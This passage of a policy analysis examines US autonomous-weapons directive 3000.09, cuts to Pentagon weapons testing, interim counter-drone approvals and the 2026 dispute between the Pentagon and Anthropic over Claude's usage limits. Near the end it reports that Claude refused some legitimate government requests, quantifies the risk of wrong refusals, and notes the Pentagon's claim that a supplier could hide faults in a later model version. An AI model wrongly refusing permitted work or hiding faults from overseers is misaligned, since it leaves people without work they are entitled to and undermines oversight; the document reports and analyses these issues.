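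Weapons that defend crewed ships are exempt only when stopping time-critical or saturation attacks. Scharre also noticed that the exemption for crewless vessels doesn't contain that limit. An anti-ship missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers the last 20 kilometres in 72 seconds, and an automatic response to it would be exempt on either kind of ship. A speedboat doing 40 knots needs about eight minutes to cover ten kilometres, which gives an operator time to look at it and decide. Firing on it automatically would be hard to fit within the exemption for crewed ships, but would fall within the one for crewless ships.

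That is backwards, because the best argument for automatic fire is that everyone aboard could die if an operator reacts too slowly. If an attack gets through to a crewless vessel, the Navy loses only the vessel and perhaps the protection it was giving to others. A fisherman in a misidentified boat would die whether or not the vessel that fired had a crew.

The exemptions also limit the vessel to countering time-critical or saturation attacks when it fires to defend a nearby crewed carrier, but not when it fires to defend itself.

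Enemy jamming could also cut the sailor's link to the vessel. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon by what engineers *designed* it to allow, so the system would presumably still count as operator-supervised without the link. The Navy could program the vessel to engage only incoming missiles while the link is down, but the exemption doesn't require that. A senior review would have been the obvious place to insist on it.

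### An approved munition with new software

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they "substantially differ" from what officials approved and put the weapon outside the approval's scope. Scharre considers this rule particularly important. It also addresses an old complaint, noted by Human Rights Watch, that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

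Take a loitering munition that officials have approved to find enemy radars by matching signals against a library. Its manufacturer could change the software in several ways:

- It adds the signal of a newly discovered enemy radar. This is probably within the approval if officials approved attacks on enemy radars in general, but perhaps not if they approved a fixed list.
- It replaces the library with a neural network that recognises radar vehicles by their appearance. The targets are the same, but the algorithm is of a different kind, and the enemy would now use painted decoys instead of false transmitters. This should need a new review.
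- It keeps the neural network and adds supply lorries to the targets. The change to the program may be small, but the munition can now mistake civilian lorries for military ones, so this should need a review too.

Monthly retraining of the neural network is harder to judge. Suppose each update changes the network's answer on 2 per cent of a fixed set of test images. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the munition might classify up to 24 per cent of the images differently. A programme office that looked only at individual updates would miss this. Under the directive, a weapon is compared with the version that officials approved, not with last month's, so the whole year's change should count.

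When officials first approve a learning system, the most important thing to settle is which later changes the approval covers. They could store a set of test images with the approval and require a new review if the network's answers on those images change by more than a fixed amount, or if its errors on civilian vehicles pass a fixed limit. Engineers could then release small fixes quickly without arguing over what "substantially" means.

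The directive now requires programmes to record any claim that a weapon fits one of the four exemptions, but it does not require a record when they conclude that a modified weapon is still covered by an earlier approval. Programmes whose software changes every month will reach that conclusion more often than they claim an exemption.

### Whether any weapon has passed

No weapon is publicly known to have passed the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo" it, according to Human Rights Watch. The Congressional Research Service found the same year that none was known to have done so, and explained that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons but said staff were "constantly having conversations" about which ones fell under the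 directive.

Two months later, *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) found no sign that anything had changed. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the review.

The 2019 statement is the most informative of these because it covers more than six years. The services may have built nothing that needed approval. Programmes may also have avoided such weapons, and Kahn reports that some Pentagon leaders saw the old directive as a bureaucratic barrier to developing them. Or a weapon that needed the review may have gone ahead without it, which was possible while the purchasing process had no step for checking. Since 2023, reviews may also have taken place in secret.

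Because of this, nobody outside the government can tell how strict the review is. The text of the directive doesn't show whether officials send weak designs back for more work or approve whatever reaches them. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, approvals, refusals and waivers each year without naming a weapon. A rival might learn from these counts that some programme exists, but would learn little about what the weapon does. Congress has asked for more than that in private, through the defence authorisation act for 2025, which requires regular reports to its defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

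### Reactions to the 2023 version

Horowitz, speaking for the Pentagon, told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Kahn agrees. She argues that the original version only identified which weapons needed extra scrutiny, but campaigners mistook it for a moratorium on autonomous weapons and some officials mistook it for an obstacle to them. She welcomes the new definitions, flowchart and working group because they make the policy's purpose clearer.

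Scharre takes a similar view but focuses on the practical changes. The old directive described a review but did not make clear how to start one or whom to ask. The new one gives programmes an office to write to and a group to advise them, which he calls the bureaucratic machinery to support the process.

Human Rights Watch calls the directive an "inadequate" response to the risks. It objects that the Pentagon can still approve any autonomous weapon, including one that targets people, and can waive the review. It wants the reviews to be transparent and the waivers rare. It also repeats a warning that more detailed procedures may speed up the development of these weapons.

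That warning is consistent with Kahn's account. If uncertainty about the review was discouraging programmes, clearer instructions will lead to more autonomous weapons, each receiving more scrutiny. Someone who thinks the military will build them anyway should welcome this, unlike someone who wants a ban. The two sides disagree much more about the weapons themselves than about what the directive does.

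Human Rights Watch is less convincing about the new definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 directive defined the term as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. The organisation fears that the term no longer covers civilians harmed by damage around a legitimate target. But the new definition still includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A Pentagon official said the change was meant to broaden the term.

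The update as a whole was more than a "clarification". The exemption for crewless vessels changed which weapons need approval, and replacing "and" with "or" changed who can ask to avoid it. A programme office would notice these changes, though they are small compared with those Human Rights Watch wanted.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update within 90 days. The update and the yearly reviews after it are meant to keep up with AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command.

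The new text must also agree with the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and giving national security staff the most advanced AI models without delay, but also for rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention the senior review or use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Drafters could therefore cite the policy either to drop the review as an unnecessary barrier or to keep it as a means of control.

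The same memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, so the directive was due a month before the methods its testing rules might refer to.

Yearly reviews would be much more frequent than in the past. According to Human Rights Watch, Pentagon directives can stay in force for up to ten years, and the only formal change to the 2012 version before its replacement was an administrative one in 2017, which the Department of Defense said updated titles and references. More frequent reviews make sense for software that engineers retrain every few months. But weapons take years to develop, so officials could approve a weapon for development under one version of the directive and review it for fielding two or three versions later. The Pentagon would need a rule on which version applies, or contractors would be designing to requirements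 that might change before they finish.

A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that American forces depend on permission to use other countries' bases and airspace, and could lose it after an accident with an autonomous weapon. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

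This is a good argument for testing weapons against deception, and it should persuade people who care mainly about military strength. It also makes low failure rates in ordinary tests less reassuring, because an enemy would cause the failure when and where it would do the most political damage.

Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on these weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He also asked about friendly fire caused by targeting software's recommendations. The 2023 directive does not clearly cover such software, so a useful answer would have to go beyond the senior review.

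One senator's letter cannot delay the update. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. This requirement gives the committees an explanation after the change is made, but no power to veto it.

No new directive was publicly known by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline. A published replacement should appear in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of current directives, which gives the date of each one and its latest change. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without announcing it, since the memorandum did not require it to publish the update and called for a classified annex within the same 90 days. But the Pentagon cleared both earlier versions for public release, and a secret directive would be of little use to the contractors who have to follow it.

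Vincent reports that the officials setting up the planned Autonomous Warfare Command intend to consult Congress by 31 December about giving it "acquisition and service-like authorities", and that, if no law follows, they expect the defense secretary to delegate the powers he already has. The command could then buy weapons itself. Those weapons would need the same approvals as others, because Directive 3000.09 applies to all combatant commands. But the directive gives the job of submitting weapons for review to the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command, and the new command would not be on that list. The update to the directive should add it by name, since it may end up buying more autonomous weapons than any of the bodies listed.

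## Testing under pressure to field quickly

At CNAS in April 2025, John Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that rivalry with China could cut testing short. He said that if leaders come to believe the United States will lose unless it fields AI as fast as possible, troops will find out in battle, with an enemy trying to make their systems fail, that those systems do not work as intended.

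Air & Space Forces Magazine also quotes Shanahan as saying that AI "is going to go stale" if engineers do not update it regularly, and that a stale system that an enemy has corrupted is worse than no AI. He wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, including after troops have it, but he was not asking the Pentagon to slow down. His warning was a prediction, so the best evidence on it is what the Pentagon did over the following 20 months.

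### Whether testing slows fielding

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made the most direct case for speed. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, reported by KJZZ, he called military AI a race in which moving too slowly is a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". He has also defended taking more risk in purchasing to reduce risk in operations, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

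This argument is strong when an attack is already under way. Suppose ten drones attack a base each month. Its current defences stop half of them, and a new system would stop eight in ten. Each month that testing delays the new system then lets three more drones through. But suppose the system has a hidden flaw that would make it shoot down a friendly aircraft about once a year at each base. If the Pentagon fields it only at that base while tests continue, engineers have about a year, on average, to find the flaw before it kills a crew, compared with about a week if it is fielded at 50 bases. The other 49 bases gain little from early fielding unless drones are attacking them too.

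Wallin thinks speed and testing do not always conflict. He objected to treating all AI alike partly because doing so slows the Pentagon down. His other proposals, such as involving operators early, are meant to find problems before they become expensive to fix.

Two earlier cases support him. A lack of confidence kept the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System out of service despite successful tests, and sidelined the Patriot after the second shootdown in 2003. More testing might have built that confidence, but it might also have confirmed that the weapons were too risky. Neither case shows how much time good testing saves.

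### Cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, seven weeks after Shanahan spoke, Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. His memo, which Breaking Defense quotes, said that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" made it harder for the Pentagon to deploy the best systems quickly. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

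The size of the cut depends on the starting point. Military Times counted the people in post before the order, while Scanlon reports later GAO figures for authorised civilian positions.

| Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in post | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Authorised civilian positions | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Programmes under the office's oversight | 265 | 173 | 35% |

The office now has almost six programmes for each authorised civilian, up from about two. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), a Democrat who opposed the order, puts the reductions at 74 per cent of staff and almost 80 per cent of the budget.

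The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, or over $6 million for each of the 48 people removed. That is far more than staff cost, so most of the saving must come from other things the office paid for. The staff numbers therefore probably understate the loss of capacity.

The services still run their own operational tests, but the order reduced the independent check on them. Scanlon reports that the GAO found the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. This is evidence of a risk, but it doesn't show that any particular weapon failed because nobody checked it.

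The order may also have cast doubt on the director's duties under Directive 3000.09, such as setting standards for the data that services collect on fielded weapons. Because these duties come from Pentagon policy rather than statute, a literal reading of the order to eliminate "non-statutory" functions could include them, even though the directive still assigns them. The Pentagon could settle the question in the updated directive by confirming these duties and giving the office the staff to carry them out.

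Outsiders also lost access to the office's findings. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in August 2026 that the office had removed its public reports from its website. Readers now need a Pentagon-issued access card, although the law requires the annual reports to be published online. A Pentagon official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

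That concern is reasonable, because an enemy who knows how a weapon fails can try to cause the failure. It justifies withholding the details of particular weaknesses, but not the fact that a weapon did badly or that testers lacked the resources to judge it. The office could publish those conclusions and put the details in a classified annex. Without the conclusions, people outside the government have much less evidence on whether the Pentagon tests its weapons enough.

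Competition was only one of the stated reasons for the cuts. Hegseth's memo cited fast deployment, but Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he also presented the order as a way to save money, and the Pentagon was reducing its whole workforce at the time. The cuts support Shanahan's prediction that testing would lose resources, but they are weaker evidence that rivalry with China was the cause.

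### The GAO's survey of ten AI projects

The GAO's review of 14 October 2026 examined how Pentagon offices that build and use AI apply "responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. It assessed them against six tenets from a 2021 memo, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department had signalled it should implement the tenets, but that they were not a formal instruction.

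According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the armed services, about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance and decision tools.

| Question | Answers | Why the answers are hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no | A team that looks carefully will find more risks |
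| Did the project's requirements align with the tenets? | 4 no | Some projects were at an early stage |
| Would the system's outputs receive continuous monitoring? | 7 yes, 3 did not know | The people answering may not have been in charge of monitoring |

The six projects with identified risks may be better run than the four without. KJZZ reports that four projects had requirements that were not aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four projects had no requirements that matched. If EconoTimes is right, the other six may have needed only one matching requirement to be left out of the count, so more than four projects may have had some requirements that did not match.

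Ten projects cannot show how common these problems are, and the GAO cautioned against generalising from them. Even if the auditors had chosen the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The survey does show that the problems exist. By mid-2025, at least three military AI projects had no responsible official who was sure that anyone would monitor them, and Directive 3000.09 requires such monitoring for weapons that need senior review.

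The survey also cannot show the effects of the push for speed, because it ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI-first" force. Surveying the same ten projects again would be more useful than a larger survey of new ones, because it could show whether officials had fixed the gaps as the projects moved towards fielding.

Testers also face some of the problems that the military services have reported. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, the Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. Wallin's proposed contract terms would address the Air Force's problem but not the Marines', which requires someone to install and maintain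 the tools.

The findings on the Pentagon's central AI office are firmer than the survey's because they are counts, not a sample. The office's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were unfinished. Its working council, where different parts of the department share methods, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that during this gap, officials in four components had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased.

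The reasons for the shortfall fit Shanahan's warning only loosely, because both new technology and ordinary reorganisation took attention away from oversight. Officials blamed the missed meetings on other work, including guidance for generative AI, and said they were unlikely to hire while the office was being restructured. The council stopped meeting before the current administration took office, so the January 2026 strategy cannot have caused the lapse.

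The GAO's argument is close to Wallin's. It warned that the missing charter and the vacancies could slow the fielding of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The Pentagon had made the same case in its 2022 plan, reasoning that people adopt systems faster when they trust them. The department accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to address the division's staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October.

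### Interim approvals for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has also directly changed how it approves some weapons. Under Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, commanders must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using a system. According to ExecutiveGov, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to "low or manageable risk", and finish the longer-term paperwork while troops use the system.

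An approval that covers a few sites and expires after a few months is close to the sensible course in the earlier example of a base under attack. It limits the harm a hidden flaw can do and gives testers a deadline. It is also better designed than the urgent-need waiver in Directive 3000.09, which has no expiry date.

The weak point is that a small amount of testing can suggest low risk. A system that causes an accident once in every 50 uses would have a better than even chance of getting through 30 trials without an accident. The Pentagon could set a minimum number of trials for interim approval and count uses in the field towards permanent approval. Operators would then have to record every engagement, including those in which the system misidentified a friendly aircraft and a person stopped the system.

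The memo bars repeat safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk, which keeps the Army from spending months on questions the Navy has already answered. But often only a review can establish whether a change creates new risk. If a manufacturer retrains the software that distinguishes drones from birds and light aircraft, it may believe the update is harmless, and under the memo that belief could be the reason nobody checks it. Running a short automated test on a fixed set of recorded tracks after every software change would give officials better evidence than the manufacturer's opinion.

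A related rule requires officials to accept tests and documents from other services, commands and federal agencies. The rule is more reasonable than it would have been a year earlier, because the task force coordinating counter-drone work adopted standard testing guidelines in March 2026. But it still lets one reviewer's mistake spread to every service that accepts the approval. If a reviewer misses a given hazard one time in five, two reviewers working independently would both miss it one time in 25. If the second relies on the first one's documents, the chance stays at one in five.

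The memo also makes it harder to refuse a request than to grant one. A refusal requires a signed explanation to the task force, and a request that gets no answer within 30 days goes to the secretary's front office. An official with doubts about a system would therefore have good reason to approve it on an interim basis. Requiring a signed summary of the test evidence with each approval would reduce this imbalance and add little work, because the evidence should already exist.

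### Project Agincourt

Two days after the counter-drone memo, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command and change how the Pentagon buys autonomous systems. Its leaders are Owen West, a Marine veteran who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems. In a letter of 19 October, quoted by MeriTalk, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". Hegseth calls the approach "warfighting acquisition". It brings companies together with military units and moves funding decisions closer to the front line.

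The command is still a proposal. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law and must tell Congress within 60 days, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation and some of its buying powers may need new legislation. Vincent reports that the project's memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee. The memo describes the command's mission as rapidly building and sustaining affordable uncrewed systems and adapting them in use, but does not mention reliability.

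Part of the approach matches what CNAS has recommended. *Safe and Effective*, published 18 months before the project, advised putting operators with developers early, which is close to what West and Strasiser plan. They also promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper." Keeping that promise would have caught the trouble with the autonomous dogfighting program, which did well in simulation but not once test pilots had to sit in the aircraft.

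The plan for judging the results is less reassuring. The National Law Review expects West's office to handle technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. West's office would therefore both recommend which systems to fund and test them during development. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would go further and create a similar command with its own operational test authority. That command would judge weapons it existed to promote, and a much smaller independent office would check its work. Congress could let the command run tests but require that the independent director approve the test plans and see the raw data.

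On 1 October the Army ordered faster fielding of several kinds of autonomous system, including "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles, by fiscal year 2028. Even if testers started at once and ran five live trials a week for two years, they would complete only about 520. If there were no failures, those trials would support a claim of about 99.4 per cent reliability, but only for one version of the software in the conditions tested.

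### What combat results can show

Combat gives evidence that a test range cannot. A real enemy tries to deceive or jam the weapon, tired crews operate it, and the weather and terrain are those of the actual war. A drone that keeps hitting targets under those conditions has overcome many of the problems that distribution shift causes. Combat can also expose ordinary faults, such as batteries that fail in the cold, much faster than planned tests.

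A short competition between weapons is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose two drones compete for a contract. The first hits its target in 80 per cent of attacks and strikes the wrong thing in 1 per cent. The second hits its target in 70 per cent and strikes the wrong thing in 0.1 per cent. Over 40 attacks each, the first drone would win by about 32 hits to 28, and it would have a two in three chance of finishing without a wrong strike. If it did, buyers would see a better weapon with a clean record. After 1,000 attacks each, the first drone would have struck about ten wrong targets and the second about one.

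Combat records also make weapons look safer than they are, because they leave out failures that units don't know about. Units have good reason to save video of a destroyed tank, but may never learn that a lorry their drone hit was carrying civilians. Wrong strikes often become known only if a survivor reports them or investigators reach the site.

A weapon's success in one war can mislead buyers about how it will perform in the next. The Patriot's automatic mode appeared to succeed in 1991, but that was a poor guide to its performance in the crowded skies of 2003. West and Strasiser accept that conditions differ between theatres, since their letter cites the Pacific and Europe to explain why commanders may need different mixes of systems. So a drone's record in one theatre should count for less in the other.

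For weapons that pick their own targets, combat results also come too late to inform the decision to use them for the first time. Directive 3000.09 requires testing, and usually senior approval, before a unit takes even a prototype to war. Combat performance can help the Pentagon decide whether to buy 10,000 more, but by then people near the battlefield have already been exposed to the risk that the first ones were unsafe.

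Competitions and exercises come early enough to help, if their organisers count attacks on the wrong objects. They could scatter buses, ambulances, friendly vehicles and civilian transmitters among the targets, and disqualify any weapon that attacks more than a set number of these objects. If each drone met 30 of them on a flight, ten flights would give 300 chances to make a mistake, at far less cost than 300 separate flights. Organisers would have to vary the objects and move them between flights, or the drone would face much the same test ten times. The risk of disqualification would give companies that wanted the contract a reason to build drones that avoid attacking the wrong objects.

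## General-purpose AI models in weapons and targeting

Organisers of a drone competition can count wrong strikes because they know what the drone is for. Counting errors is much harder with a general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people can ask to translate a message, write software or rank a list of targets. The Pentagon's AI principle on reliability calls for testing within "defined uses", but companies sell these models for almost any use.

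### Testing a model without a fixed use

Testers of a radar-hunting drone can list the radars and other transmitters it may encounter and choose test cases from that list, but they cannot do this for a language model because its users decide every day what to ask. The model's overall reliability therefore changes with the mix of requests, as a weapon's changes with the weather, even if the model gets no worse at any task.

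The model also changes more often than a weapon does. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic has to train a new Claude model that completely replaces the old one, because it cannot update a model as a firm updates ordinary software. Earlier test results therefore describe a model the Pentagon no longer uses.

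Retesting within 30 days is possible but takes preparation. If the Pentagon defined 50 uses for a model and wanted to show 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence in each, it would need 14,950 trials without an error. A computer could run them quickly if officials had already written the questions and the right answers. But some uses have no answer key, and only a person can judge, for example, whether a summary left out an important report. If people judged every trial at ten minutes each, the work would occupy about 16 of them for a month, more than half the number of civilians left in the Pentagon's operational test office.

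Testers may also know little about how a company trained its model, because the access rules in the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual do not yet cover generative AI, so they judge Claude mostly by its answers. Before the Pentagon approves a new version, it and its cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and baseline models. An Anthropic executive gave this account, but the government relied on it too.

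Such tests can support a claim that a model is reliable for one job. The Pentagon could approve one version of a model, with fixed instructions, data sources and displays, for ranking suspected radar sites, and require new tests before anyone used it for something else. A general-purpose model could meet the reliability principle that way, but the Pentagon could not approve it for every purpose at once.

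### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's strategy mostly takes the opposite approach. It directs officials to use models without company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. He required metrics for speed, usage and mission impact, but none for how often a model makes mistakes.

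He also told the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but the strategy does not mention it, and the board may have no power over it. The under secretary also oversees the directive's standards for developmental testing, so the same official is responsible for setting test standards and removing obstacles to fielding.

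Under a contract that permits any lawful use, the Pentagon could still limit each model to the uses it has tested. But officials would have to write those limits themselves, including some that Anthropic's usage policy had supplied. The company described its policy as covering uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", much as an engine maker states a maximum operating temperature. A buyer who rejects the maker's limit needs its own tests to set another.

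### How the dispute unfolded

The California court's order sets out most of the events:

- From 2024, US defence and intelligence agencies use Claude. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allows uses such as offensive cyber operations but always prohibits lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.
- In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asks Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agrees to drop most of them but keeps those two.
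- On 24 February 2026, Hegseth meets Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and calls the company's concerns "understandable". He gives it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he will label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.
- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refuses.
- On 27 February, President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company.
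- On 3 March, Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He does so under two separate laws.
- On 9 March, Anthropic sues in California and in Washington.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is a danger to military systems and the other that it is essential to them. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a new contract.

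### Whether Claude is ready and who decides

Anthropic's first argument was about reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company based its limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail. The argument could stop applying, because a later model might pass tests that Claude would fail.

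The court's account of the emails gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot check how far Claude falls short. But Directive 3000.09 requires whoever wants to field an autonomous weapon to show that it works, and critics do not have to prove that it is unsafe. The Pentagon's published reasons for acting against Anthropic include no test showing that Claude works.

The second argument was about who sets the limits. Amodei said that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values, and Anthropic said that dropping its limits would contradict its own values. Better models would not remove this objection. It supports the ban on mass surveillance more than the ban on autonomous weapons, because Anthropic worried mainly that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written for, and a model that did this surveillance without errors would make that problem worse.

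Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it switch to another supplier. He claimed a right not to sell Claude for two purposes, but the Pentagon thought his position went further than that. The table lists its reasons, taken mainly from a four-page memo by Michael and the government's later filings.

| The Pentagon's reason | Evidence in the California case |
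|---|---|
| The law already limits military use, so a supplier's extra limits are an "operational veto" | The limits were in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude |
| Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations | Michael says its executives told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call for permission, in real time, to make an exception |
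| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and the government stopped relying on this claim |
| Anthropic could hide biases or faults in a later version | Many software suppliers could do this. Michael's memo did not explain why tests of each version would miss it |
| Claude had refused legitimate requests | In 2025 a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this |
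| An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation | Anthropic took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon that it had no objection |
| Anthropic had become "hostile" in the press and lost the Pentagon's trust | The judge treated this as evidence of retaliation for protected speech |

The Pentagon's strongest point is that, if Michael's account of the phone call is accurate, a commander under missile attack could have needed a company's permission to use a system already in service. No military could accept that, but the two sides could have removed the problem by agreeing on the exceptions in advance. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Joel Thayer argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military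 uses.

The complaint about refusals is also an argument about reliability. A model that wrongly refused one request in 1,000 would have about an 86 per cent chance of wrongly refusing at least one in an operation with 2,000 requests. Testers can measure wrong refusals as easily as wrong targets, and they should report both, because a company can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other.

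Other companies' models could also have hidden faults or wrongly refuse requests. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Changing supplier removes a contract dispute, but OpenAI's models need the same tests.

### The rulings in California and Washington

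On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the California case. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

A month later, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), that law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. The way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched a deployed model. Military Times' *US appeals court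 upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that it had punished speech, while the majority in Washington found that it had reacted to a failed negotiation. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to use in a weapon.

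At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every large language model. If they justify excluding Claude, they also justify strict tests of whatever replaces it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, warns that the ruling could apply to many other suppliers simply because they can alter their products.

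On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts under the second law.

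### CNAS's work and language models

Michael Horowitz, the CNAS author who went on to oversee the 2023 directive, commented on its planned rewrite in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He said the drafters had made the directive adaptable to new technology. He was not very worried about possible changes, because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields. He wanted Congress to pass a law that keeps people at the centre of decisions to use force.

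His trust is reasonable for weapons that go through the normal process, where commanders have rejected systems they thought too risky. That trust is harder to justify for language models, because the defense secretary has listed testing among the blockers.

CNAS's papers on testing came out before the break with Anthropic, but two of their arguments apply directly. Wallin wanted different criteria for personnel software and for weapons. Because one language model can do both jobs, those criteria have to depend on the use rather than the product. Scharre's 2016 warning about identical software applies even more strongly. If one model drafts intelligence summaries for every command, a single flaw, such as a tendency to treat old reports as current, could mislead all of them at the same time.

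### Software that proposes targets

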